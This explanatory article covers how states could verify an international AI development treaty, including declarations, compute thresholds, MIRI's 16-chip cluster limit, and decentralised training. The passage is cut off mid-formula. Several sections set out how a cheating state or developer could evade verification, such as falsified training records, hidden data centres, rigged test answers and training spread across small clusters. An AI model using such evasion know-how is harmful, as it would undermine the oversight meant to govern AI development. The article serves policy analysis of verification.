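# Verifying an international AI development treaty: what must be observed and what can stay private

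## What a verifier must establish, and what people want kept private

An international AI development treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how they build powerful artificial intelligence. It might limit the size of the models they train, for instance, or specify tests a model must pass before release. No such treaty is in force. Rival states would probably sign one only if each could verify that the others were complying. The verifier, which could be a government or an international body, checks whether the inspected party, a state or company, is complying. Some papers call the inspected party the "Prover", a word from computer security.

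An inspector with free access to an AI company could settle most questions about compliance, but would also obtain the company's most valuable files and its customers' conversations. Much of the research on verification therefore looks for ways to check compliance without giving inspectors that access.

### Why verifiers look at chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting them. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both use compute, which can mean either computing power or the total amount of calculation. Engineers measure that total in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. The largest training runs take well over 10^25 FLOP. Training and inference run on AI chips, specialised processors that normally sit in data centres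 by the thousand. Chips are often compared with NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. A chip of equal speed counts as one H100-equivalent.

Besides compute, a developer needs algorithms and data, which are files that someone can copy in minutes and carry out in a pocket. Chips are harder to hide and come from few suppliers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that the compute used to train frontier models (the most capable of their time) has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

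*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the verifier's task. The researchers considered tracking other resources, but electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space, so they concluded that accounting for chips intrudes least. The paper covers only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Frontier developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

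A data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing, so inspectors need to see more than the building. Testing the products that a company sells to the public is not enough either, because it misses systems the company never released and because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a dishonest developer might recognise the tester's questions or internet address and rig the answers. Inspectors also cannot determine what a model is capable of by examining its inner workings. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, current techniques are too weak for that, and developers themselves struggle to verify many properties of their own systems.

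### The four questions

Baker and colleagues start from declarations. Organisations with large amounts of compute would report which clusters of chips they own and what they used them for, preferably through technology that keeps the contents secret. The verifier then has to find out whether the declarations are true, whether the declared activity is allowed, and whether anything is missing. The paper, a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, adapts a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and divides the task into four questions:

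1. Did the inspected party produce its declared models and outputs in the way it claims?
2. Do those models and outputs have the properties that the rules require?
3. Does the declared work account for everything that the known data centres did?
4. Does anyone have hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

If all four answers are satisfactory, it follows that nobody used large-scale compute to break the rules.

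Suppose, for example, that a treaty caps any single training run at 10^25 FLOP. A state declares one data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. It reports that over 90 days the chips carried out one training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and otherwise answered customers' requests.

The verifier must first establish that the declared code, run on the declared data, produced the declared model. The obvious way to cheat is to train a large model and submit the records of a small one. One way to catch this is to rerun a few randomly chosen segments of the training. Inference and ordinary computing also have to be checked. If a state reports that its chips spent a week on weather simulation, the verifier must confirm that they did.

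If the record is true, the verifier can use it to work out whether the run stayed under the cap. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 13.3 trillion tokens would therefore take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty allows. If the treaty also bans some kinds of training data, such as certain biological sequences, the verifier would look for them at this stage. An inspected party can fail this stage even if its declaration is honest. For example, it might report a deployment that lacked the required approval and hope that the verifier overlooks it.

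The verifier must also compare the declared run with the site's total capacity. Chips run well below their peak speed in real training. At 40% of peak, the 10,000 chips would finish the declared run in about 23 days. Over the full 90 days they could do roughly 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the declared run accounts for only about a quarter of that. Unless the state can show that the rest was used to serve customers, the verifier cannot rule out two more runs, each over the limit.

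All of this could check out while a second data centre of the same size, unknown to the verifier, exceeded the cap in about a month. Even careful inspection of the declared site would not reveal the second one, so the verifier needs other evidence, such as chip sales records, satellite images, intelligence or information from an employee.

A violator will exploit whichever question the verifier is worst at answering. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that the whole scheme's chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at its weakest point. If inspectors would catch 95% of false training records but only 30% of hidden sites, the overall chance is about 30%. This rule of thumb doesn't account for a violator who breaks the rules a little in several places, for example by combining some unexplained time at a declared site with a small undeclared site. To address this, they propose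 setting the threshold for each question below the treaty's own limit, perhaps at half of it.

### How the evidence depends on the rule

Advance notice is the lightest obligation that states are likely to consider. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. The verifier learns who is training and on roughly what scale, but needs to know little about the model itself. If a developer owns its chips, there is no rental company to confirm the notice, so someone still has to know where the large clusters are.

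A cap on the size of training runs is much harder to verify, because the verifier must show that no run anywhere exceeded it. Checking that one particular run stayed under the limit is fairly easy, but ruling out violations elsewhere requires an account of all the known sites and good reason to think there are no others. A cap also becomes less effective over time. As chips become faster and more plentiful and algorithms more efficient, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, and a violation takes fewer resources. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier development while defences catch up, and mention rules on chip manufacturing, and perhaps on compute-intensive research into algorithms, as a costly way to gain more time.

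If a treaty requires safety tests, the verifier has to run them, or have them run faithfully on its behalf, and then establish that the model now serving customers is the one that passed. A developer could submit a model that passes and deploy a different one, so inference matters as much as training.

The evidence needed to verify a halt depends on what has to stop. If states agreed to stop all large-scale training, any run would be a breach, so the verifier would not need to judge how big or dangerous it was, but would have to tell training from inference on chips that can do both. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo lists this among the claims that its technology might one day check. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a stake in the matter. If the halt covers only one risky model, the signs of a breach would be a better-performing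 successor with a suspect training history or new output from the shelved model.

Verifying compliance with a rule does not show that the rule is a good one. A verifier may prove that a model took fewer than 10^25 FLOP to train, but the model may still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat writing rules that capture the real danger as a separate, unsolved problem.

Verification, which finds out whether a party broke the rule, is also separate from enforcement, which penalises or stops the violation. In nuclear non-proliferation, the IAEA checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council. After an ambiguous finding, a verifier might ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, then demand that a cluster pause. After a clear violation, states could impose sanctions or abandon their own restraint, and Baker and colleagues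 also list cyber and physical attacks as options.

In practice, verification and enforcement can overlap. Engineers could design chips that will not run prohibited jobs, which would both verify and enforce compliance. A list of data centre locations would help inspectors, but also anyone planning to bomb the data centres. For such mechanisms, the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

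### Three meanings of "private"

A promise that verification will "protect privacy" may refer to individual privacy, company secrets or state secrets. Individual privacy covers the questions people ask a chatbot, the personal details in a training set, and what a researcher says to colleagues or does on a computer at home. The most important company secrets are model weights and training algorithms, which a competitor could use immediately. State secrets include how much compute the armed forces have, where it is and what they do with it.

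Baker and colleagues use one term, "confidentiality-preserving", for all of these. That is reasonable for designing a device, but a single term makes it easy to miss that a measure that protects one kind of secret can weaken protection for another.

Power meters on chips, for example, record how hard the chips are working without directly revealing what they are calculating, so customers' data and model weights stay private. But the meters do disclose how much computing a site does, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location and capacity may reveal other strategically valuable information. A defence ministry might object to the meters more strongly than any chatbot user would.

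A trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have checked and secured, has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It takes in sensitive records and releases little more than a verdict, so it could keep a rival from copying the weights. But if the verdict must cover inference, the company has to keep some of its users' requests and the model's answers until the test is done. Those users would have more privacy if the company deleted the records promptly. Interviews with staff don't require inspectors to take any files, but they put a burden on employees, particularly if they involve lie detection, which Baker and colleagues consider open to abuse.

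The secrets also differ in how much harm a leak would do. Declaring who owns which chips is less sensitive than declaring what the chips computed, which would reveal an AI company's core intellectual property. Even rivals have exchanged information of the first kind, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments will negotiate any treaty in close contact with their large companies, and both will probably defend their own secrets more vigorously than those of the people whose conversations pass through the data centres.

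### The political position in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported more than 1,200 signatories and noted that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has since recommended that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

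Those talks have advanced, but not yet to a limit on development. In late September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. That channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

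Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) recorded that Trump, back in Washington, spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The two leaders also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. These talks may lead to something looser than a treaty with inspectors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expected an arrangement of technical channels and political oversight, after a process of at least one to two years.

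David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, objected in September that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check any promise it made. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

This is close to right as a description of 2026, but it goes well beyond the evidence as a claim about what is possible at all. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around verification based on chips or attached devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelence work could begin sooner, but how much they would catch is unclear. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, made deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concluded that states could probably verify rules on data centres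 within a few years if they made a serious effort. Experts are much more divided on building verification into the hardware itself. The estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board gathered range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into claims that each could check. They caution that the available methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

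## Which computers a treaty would cover

Almost any modern computer can train a small AI model, but only large clusters of AI chips can train a powerful one in a reasonable time. The main proposal for protecting privacy would therefore have states monitor only these large clusters. They wouldn't need to inspect home computers, which are far too slow to train a frontier model.

How much privacy people keep depends on how many chips a computer must have before the treaty covers it. Published proposals set this threshold anywhere from eight chips to thousands. A high threshold affects few owners, but it lets a violator use larger computers outside the treaty. Lowering it brings in universities and small companies, and verifiers must then look for small sites, which are much harder to detect.

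### Limits on runs and limits on clusters

A limit on a training run caps the total calculation, in FLOP, that a developer may put into a model. A limit on a cluster sets the speed, in FLOP per second, above which a group of chips becomes a "covered cluster" that its owner must register and open to monitoring. Total calculation is speed multiplied by time, so even a slow cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough.

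A treaty needs limits on both runs and clusters. If it limited only runs, the verifier would in principle have to watch every computer, since any of them could be slowly carrying out a forbidden run. A limit on clusters alone would let the verifier locate the large machines but would not restrict how their owners used them. States could ban large clusters outright, but that would shut down the services that now run on them. Negotiators therefore have to choose the two limits together, and the cluster limit should be low enough that chips below it would take impractically long to complete a forbidden run.

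Governments have already written compute thresholds for training runs into law. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither regime places any duty on inference.

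Total FLOP is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is what people worry about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, explains why it uses this measure anyway in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before starting it, but nobody can tell what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Outsiders can also check the total by monitoring the chips.

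However, FLOP is only loosely linked to capability. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who found four ways to build a frontier-level model while staying under a run limit. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or spend unusually large amounts of compute on inference. Extra inference doesn't add to the training total, so lowering the run limit wouldn't prevent this last method.

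### Where the proposals draw the line

Baker and colleagues set the threshold for "large-scale" at thousands of chips, which excludes nearly everyone except large AI companies, cloud providers and governments. The leading developers' clusters are so large that a higher threshold would probably still cover frontier training.

MIRI's limits are much lower. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable AI. Its numerical limits, which they describe as best guesses, are:

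- **16 H100-equivalents:** states would register and monitor any larger cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **10^22 FLOP:** developers would need approval before starting a larger training run, and inspectors would monitor it.
- **10^23 FLOP:** nobody could carry out more than this amount of post-training, which means further training of an existing model.
- **10^24 FLOP:** nobody could carry out a larger training run of any kind.

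The separate limit on post-training deals with models that people already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had released the weights publicly, so no treaty could recall them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models but not improve them much, so they count any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. The coalition could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

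Chips count as one cluster under the draft if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. Two servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would be exactly at the limit of 16 H100s, and a third would exceed it. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. MIRI has since added a memory limit, described in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), to make networks of small machines less useful to a violator.

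Someone whose chips fall below the cluster limit does not have to register them or accept monitoring, but still has to obey the limits on training runs. For example, the owner of 16 H100s would break the treaty by training a model with 10^24 FLOP, just as a large company would.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggested a stricter limit, which would make it illegal to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. According to a note to the draft treaty on the book's website, 16 chips is twice the limit the book called clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time.

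In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four named a limit. The four are MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025). The table gives their cluster limits in H100-equivalents, converted from FLOP per second.

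| Proposal | Largest unmonitored cluster | Runs needing a licence or monitoring | Banned runs | Largest permitted cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 16 | above 10^22 FLOP | above 10^24 FLOP | no limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | about 100 | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^27 FLOP | about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | about 1,000 | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^27 FLOP | about 100,000 |
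| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no limit given | no limit given | above 10^25 FLOP | no limit given |

The proposals differ by a factor of 1,000 on which runs to ban, even though all four aim to prevent the same kind of catastrophe. The gap between MIRI's threshold and that of Baker and colleagues is also wide. If 2,000 H100s ran for two months at half their peak speed, they would complete about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly where "large-scale" computing begins for Baker and colleagues, but it is five times the level at which MIRI would ban a run.

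The proposals also differ in how quickly a cluster that stays under the limit on computing speed could reach the limit on total training compute. At half of peak speed, a cluster just under Miotti and colleagues' speed limit would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, where their licensing begins, while one just under Aguirre's speed limit would reach his training limit in less than eight months.

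### What 16 chips could do

At 16-bit precision, 16 H100s have a peak speed of about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues consider optimistic but realistic, the cluster runs at about 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Dividing each limit by that speed gives the time a run of that size would take. The table also gives times for other cluster sizes and for 8-bit arithmetic. The last row is for a run as large as the largest known in late 2025.

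| Size of run | 8 H100s, 16-bit | 16 H100s, 16-bit | 16 H100s, 8-bit | 64 H100s, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 29 days | 15 days | 7 days | 4 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10 months | 5 months | 2.4 months | 5 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 years | 2,000 years | 1,000 years | 500 years |

The owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could therefore train a model past the threshold for compulsory monitoring, 10^22 FLOP, in about two weeks without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues accept this, arguing that models trained with around that much compute have so far looked harmless. They chose the threshold mainly to keep hobbyists from crossing it by accident. The same owner could not reach frontier scale in a lifetime. Even a training run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy all 16 chips for years, while they aged and better ones came onto the market.

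A 16-chip limit protects the ban on training large new models much better than it protects the limit on post-training existing ones. Five months is a long time for a training run, but a determined group could manage it, and could start from an openly released model that a company had already used far more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

Training at lower precision shortens all of these times. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so MIRI gives 7.3 days and two years for the runs that take 15 days and four years at 16 bits. Some newer chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which could halve the times again if developers found a way to train well at that precision.

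The draft treaty accounts for lower-precision arithmetic when counting the operations in a run. Inspectors would count either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer would not gain a larger allowance by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. The switch would not change the measured size of a cluster either, because the draft measures chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores 990 × 16 at 16-bit precision and 1,980 × 8 at 8-bit precision, and both come to 15,840. An unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the forbidden total sooner by using lower precision, even though it would count as no larger than before.

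### The argument that 16 is too low

A commenter on MIRI's proposal objected that a 16-chip limit is needlessly strict. The largest training runs of the time had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and had caused no catastrophe. A 16-chip cluster would need almost 2,000 years to match them, far longer than any ban is likely to last. The commenter proposed a limit of about 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years to match those runs if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

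MIRI replied that its treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit 500 times lower than the commenter's figure, and that this difference explained most of the disagreement. It also recommended assuming that training uses 8-bit precision. On those assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the limit in about six months.

The choice of chip limit depends mostly on which models a treaty should forbid. A limit of 64 chips is already cautious if the world can tolerate more models like those at the 2025 frontier, but it is too high if the ban must hold at 10^24 FLOP. The commenter's allowance for better algorithms looks too small in either case, because at recent rates of progress a tenfold gain takes only about two years.

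MIRI proposes a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It doesn't claim that models trained with 10^24 FLOP are dangerous now. DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times as much, has been openly available since 2024. But MIRI assumed that a treaty would take one or two years to come into force, by which time developers would be able to train more capable models with the same compute. It calls its choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would still be too little for a superintelligence, and says that negotiators should study the question much further.

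Yudkowsky and Soares defend their eight-chip limit in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They concede that people would lose something, but they argue that hampering a few interesting projects with too low a limit is better than killing everyone with too high a one, so humanity shouldn't try to find out exactly how large a safe data centre can be. A reader who accepts their view of the danger has good reason to prefer a low number. But the same reasoning supports the lower of any two limits, so it can't be used to choose between 16, eight and one. Scher and colleagues chose 16 for MIRI's draft partly because lower limits would be even harder to police.

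### Gaming cards and laptops

The draft treaty leaves the definition of "AI chip" to a later annex. For most private owners, that definition matters more than the number 16, because it determines whether their graphics cards count. The graphics processing unit (GPU) in a gaming computer is similar to the chips in AI data centres. The central processing unit (CPU), which runs a computer's ordinary software, is much slower at AI work.

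The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book compared H100s with consumer CPUs and concluded that H100s are typically tens to thousands of times better at AI tasks. A critic called this the wrong comparison, because owners of gaming GPUs would run into the limit first. Laptops also get much of their computing power for AI from their GPUs. A contributor to the supplement agreed that the limit would begin to matter with GPUs, and guessed that an H100 is 3 to 300 times better than most consumer laptops, though there was no good study to cite. The H100's advantage over the best consumer GPUs is probably less than tenfold. Some desktop GPUs that NVIDIA sells for AI work come within a factor of three of the H100, and the contributor expected a treaty to control them.

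The same contributor defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a measure of the treaty's burden, arguing that a ban on the best gaming cards would be tolerable, while a ban on laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible. That is a fair point about the burden, but the original comparison is still a poor guide to who would be affected.

The two kinds of chip also differ in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while NVIDIA's RTX 5080 and 5090 gaming cards have 16 and 32. Training a large model on gaming cards would require splitting it among many of them and moving data between them.

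If gaming cards counted, and a top card were worth between a tenth and a third of an H100, the limit would fall between 48 and 160 cards. A household with one or two cards would be far below it, but an animation studio or a large internet café with 100 cards in one building might have to register.

Several researchers would avoid this by leaving consumer cards out. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a treaty could probably exempt gaming GPUs, though they acknowledge that the best ones are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips and may even be better value. They argue that if a state or a major company used gaming cards on a large scale, intelligence agencies and data-centre inspections would probably reveal it quickly. Distributors could also show, for a random sample of cards, that ordinary consumers had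 bought them. Malicious groups could still obtain modest amounts of compute from gaming cards, but Aarne and Petrie don't think that justifies restricting everyone.

US export controls already have a similar gap. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that the rules largely exempt consumer GPUs, even though some suit compute-intensive work and could substitute for the restricted chips. Export rules also judge each chip by its own performance. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such rules assume that someone can stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so. MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by adding up the capacity of the whole cluster, but this works only for the chips that the draft counts.

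### Who a 16-chip limit would catch

Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and a collection of old games consoles would have far less computing power than that. Exceeding even Yudkowsky and Soares's limit would take at least $270,000 worth of chips.

Some organisations, however, would have to register their computers, such as a university department with three eight-chip servers. Koopmanschap and Barten mention a site labelled a small university cluster, with a power capacity of about 0.5 megawatts. By their rule of thumb, that could power around 500 H100s, about thirty times MIRI's limit.

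Many start-ups rent chips from cloud companies. They would have no cluster to register, but their work would run in a monitored data centre even if they used only a few chips. A start-up that owned a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. But it would be a real loss for a company or laboratory that keeps its own machines so that nobody else has access to them.

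The limits on runs would probably affect these groups more than the limit on clusters. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same prices, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000, which a university group, a start-up or even a hobbyist could spend on rented chips. Above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to give the coalition's staff supervised access to all the training code and data, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors had both approved in writing. Baker and colleagues' scheme would cover almost none of this work.

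### Why the limits would have to change

More efficient algorithms would quickly weaken MIRI's limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and MIRI says more recent data indicate a much faster decline. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in two weeks.

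A treaty could try to keep up by lowering the cluster limit at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and say that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. This is their main reason for combining the limits with restrictions on AI research, which are meant to slow the decline.

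Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A similar discovery while a treaty is in force could make its limits obsolete with little warning.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a fixed amount of computing power, so more people will own that much as chips become faster and cheaper. A single rack of 72 newer NVIDIA Blackwell chips already exceeds it. If the limit stayed the same, it would cover more and more ordinary owners while giving less and less protection against dangerous models.

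Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would administer the treaty day to day and could propose new limits for runs or clusters. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The technical body would watch for progress in algorithms partly by examining the permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If waiting would create a security risk, its director could impose new limits immediately for 30 days. They would then lapse unless the Council approved them, and either country could block approval. The technical body could therefore react quickly to a discovery, but a country that benefited from the old limit could bring it back after a month.

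Scher and colleagues also suggest that states could phase in the cluster limit, declaring and consolidating all sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but a cheating state would have longer to hide chips.

There is little room to lower the limit below 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible future limit, but MIRI admits that even clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as limits fall, finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. They estimate that unconcealed sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times MIRI's limit.

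## Whether ordinary computers could be combined into a forbidden training run

A treaty that monitors only large clusters relies on the assumption that machines below the threshold cannot together do what the treaty forbids. If someone could train a frontier model on home computers linked over the internet, inspectors would have to monitor home computers too. The assumption must also hold for AI chips that an owner has spread among many buildings, with too few in each to require registration.

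For home computers the assumption looks safe for now. For small clusters of AI chips it has already begun to fail.

### How developers split training among machines

In a data centre, each group of chips usually holds a full copy of the model and works on a different batch of data. At every step, each group calculates how the model's weights should change, and the groups average these changes, called gradients, to keep the copies identical. A large run has many thousands of steps, so developers connect the chips with specialised high-speed equipment inside a single cluster, as Kryś and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

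Home internet is far too slow for combining ordinary computers into a forbidden training run. A model with 91 billion parameters produces about 182 gigabytes of gradients per training step at 16-bit precision. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second can send that in under four seconds, but a home connection of 100 megabits per second needs about four hours. Over 100,000 steps, sending gradients over the home connection would take 46 years.

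Newer methods need much less traffic. In DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training; Douillard and colleagues, 2023), each copy trains alone for a number of steps before the machines exchange anything. Later versions compress the changes and send them in portions while the chips keep calculating. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the combined saving at about a hundredfold. That would cut the 46 years to five or six months, much of which would overlap with the calculation.

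This saving makes training less efficient, because copies that train separately drift apart. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares two copies to walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. More compute is wasted as the number of copies grows. In his model of such runs, drift alone leaves between 15% and 90% of the compute useful. Exchanging results less often wastes another 2 to 10%, and compression about 1%.

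Memory is a bigger obstacle for household machines, because training a model takes several times more memory than storing its weights. In Rahman's calculations, the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s are enough to train a model of about 91 billion parameters, or 14 bytes per parameter. At that ratio, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes could train a model of little more than 2 billion parameters. Llama 3.1, a large model that Meta released openly in 2024, has 405 billion, so training a single copy would require the memory of nearly 180 of those cards.

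Developers can also split one copy of the model among several machines. Epoch AI notes that consumer GPUs with little memory could then take part without limiting the model's size, and the company Pluralis Research has experimented with this. But the machines must pass intermediate results to one another within every training step, and compressing those results to send them over the internet makes them less accurate. On Rahman's cautious assumptions, splitting a model into eight stages leaves only 56% of the useful compute, and a chain of 180 gaming cards would lose far more.

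Network delay adds little to training time, because signals cross the internet in perhaps a tenth of a second and each exchange of data takes far longer. Waiting for slow or broken machines is a more serious problem, especially with home computers, which vary widely in speed and get switched off. Decoupled DiLoCo, a version of DiLoCo that Google researchers published in 2026, partly solves this problem by letting copies of the model run at their own pace and tolerating failures. It can also mix different types of chip.

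### How far decentralised training has come

The largest published training run that uses these methods produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Participants trained it over the internet, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. According to Rahman, it matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, after training on substantially less text. The chips spent 94.5% of their time calculating, so the slow connections caused little delay.

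The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in July, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, that the largest successful decentralised run had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. He doesn't name the run, but the figure fits Covenant-72B, which used just under 0.1% of the compute of the largest run known in late 2025 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP). If GPT-5 counts as the frontier, Alexander's figure is too low by a factor of seven, because Covenant-72B used 0.7% of the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

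He adds that even this run used specialised AI chips, spread across different places. The run therefore gives evidence about what scattered clusters of these chips can do, but little about what laptops can do.

How reassuring the 0.1% is depends on where the treaty sets its limits. If a treaty banned runs above 10^26 FLOP, Covenant-72B's training run would be about 200 times too small to be banned. Under MIRI's draft, however, the same run would be 48 times the size at which a developer needs approval, and almost half the size at which runs are banned.

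Large companies have their own reason to improve these methods, because they want to train one model across several sites. Epoch AI researchers have described how 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, could work on a single run. Kryś and colleagues note that the United States has a lot of unused fibre that could carry such traffic. Each of those data centres would be far above any proposed threshold, so this would not create a new way to hide training, but the verifier would have to add up the computation that different sites put into the same model.

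### Small clusters of AI chips

Rahman, who works at MIRI, set out to test a weak point in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The draft already counts chips as one cluster if they work together on a job, so a secret network of small sites would break the rules. But MIRI conceded in April 2026 that this rule would be hard to enforce. A single site with 16 chips would look legal to an inspector, and its owner could deny any connection to the others. Scher and colleagues had expected ordinary internet connections to be too slow for large-scale training.

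Rahman reviewed the published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator that extrapolates their results to larger runs. MIRI summarised the work in April, and the full paper followed in May. The paper assumes a well-funded developer with up to two years to finish the run, using sites that each have at most 16 H100-equivalents and a broadband connection of 100 megabits per second.

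Two years would make no sense today, because a developer who started later with better chips and algorithms would finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

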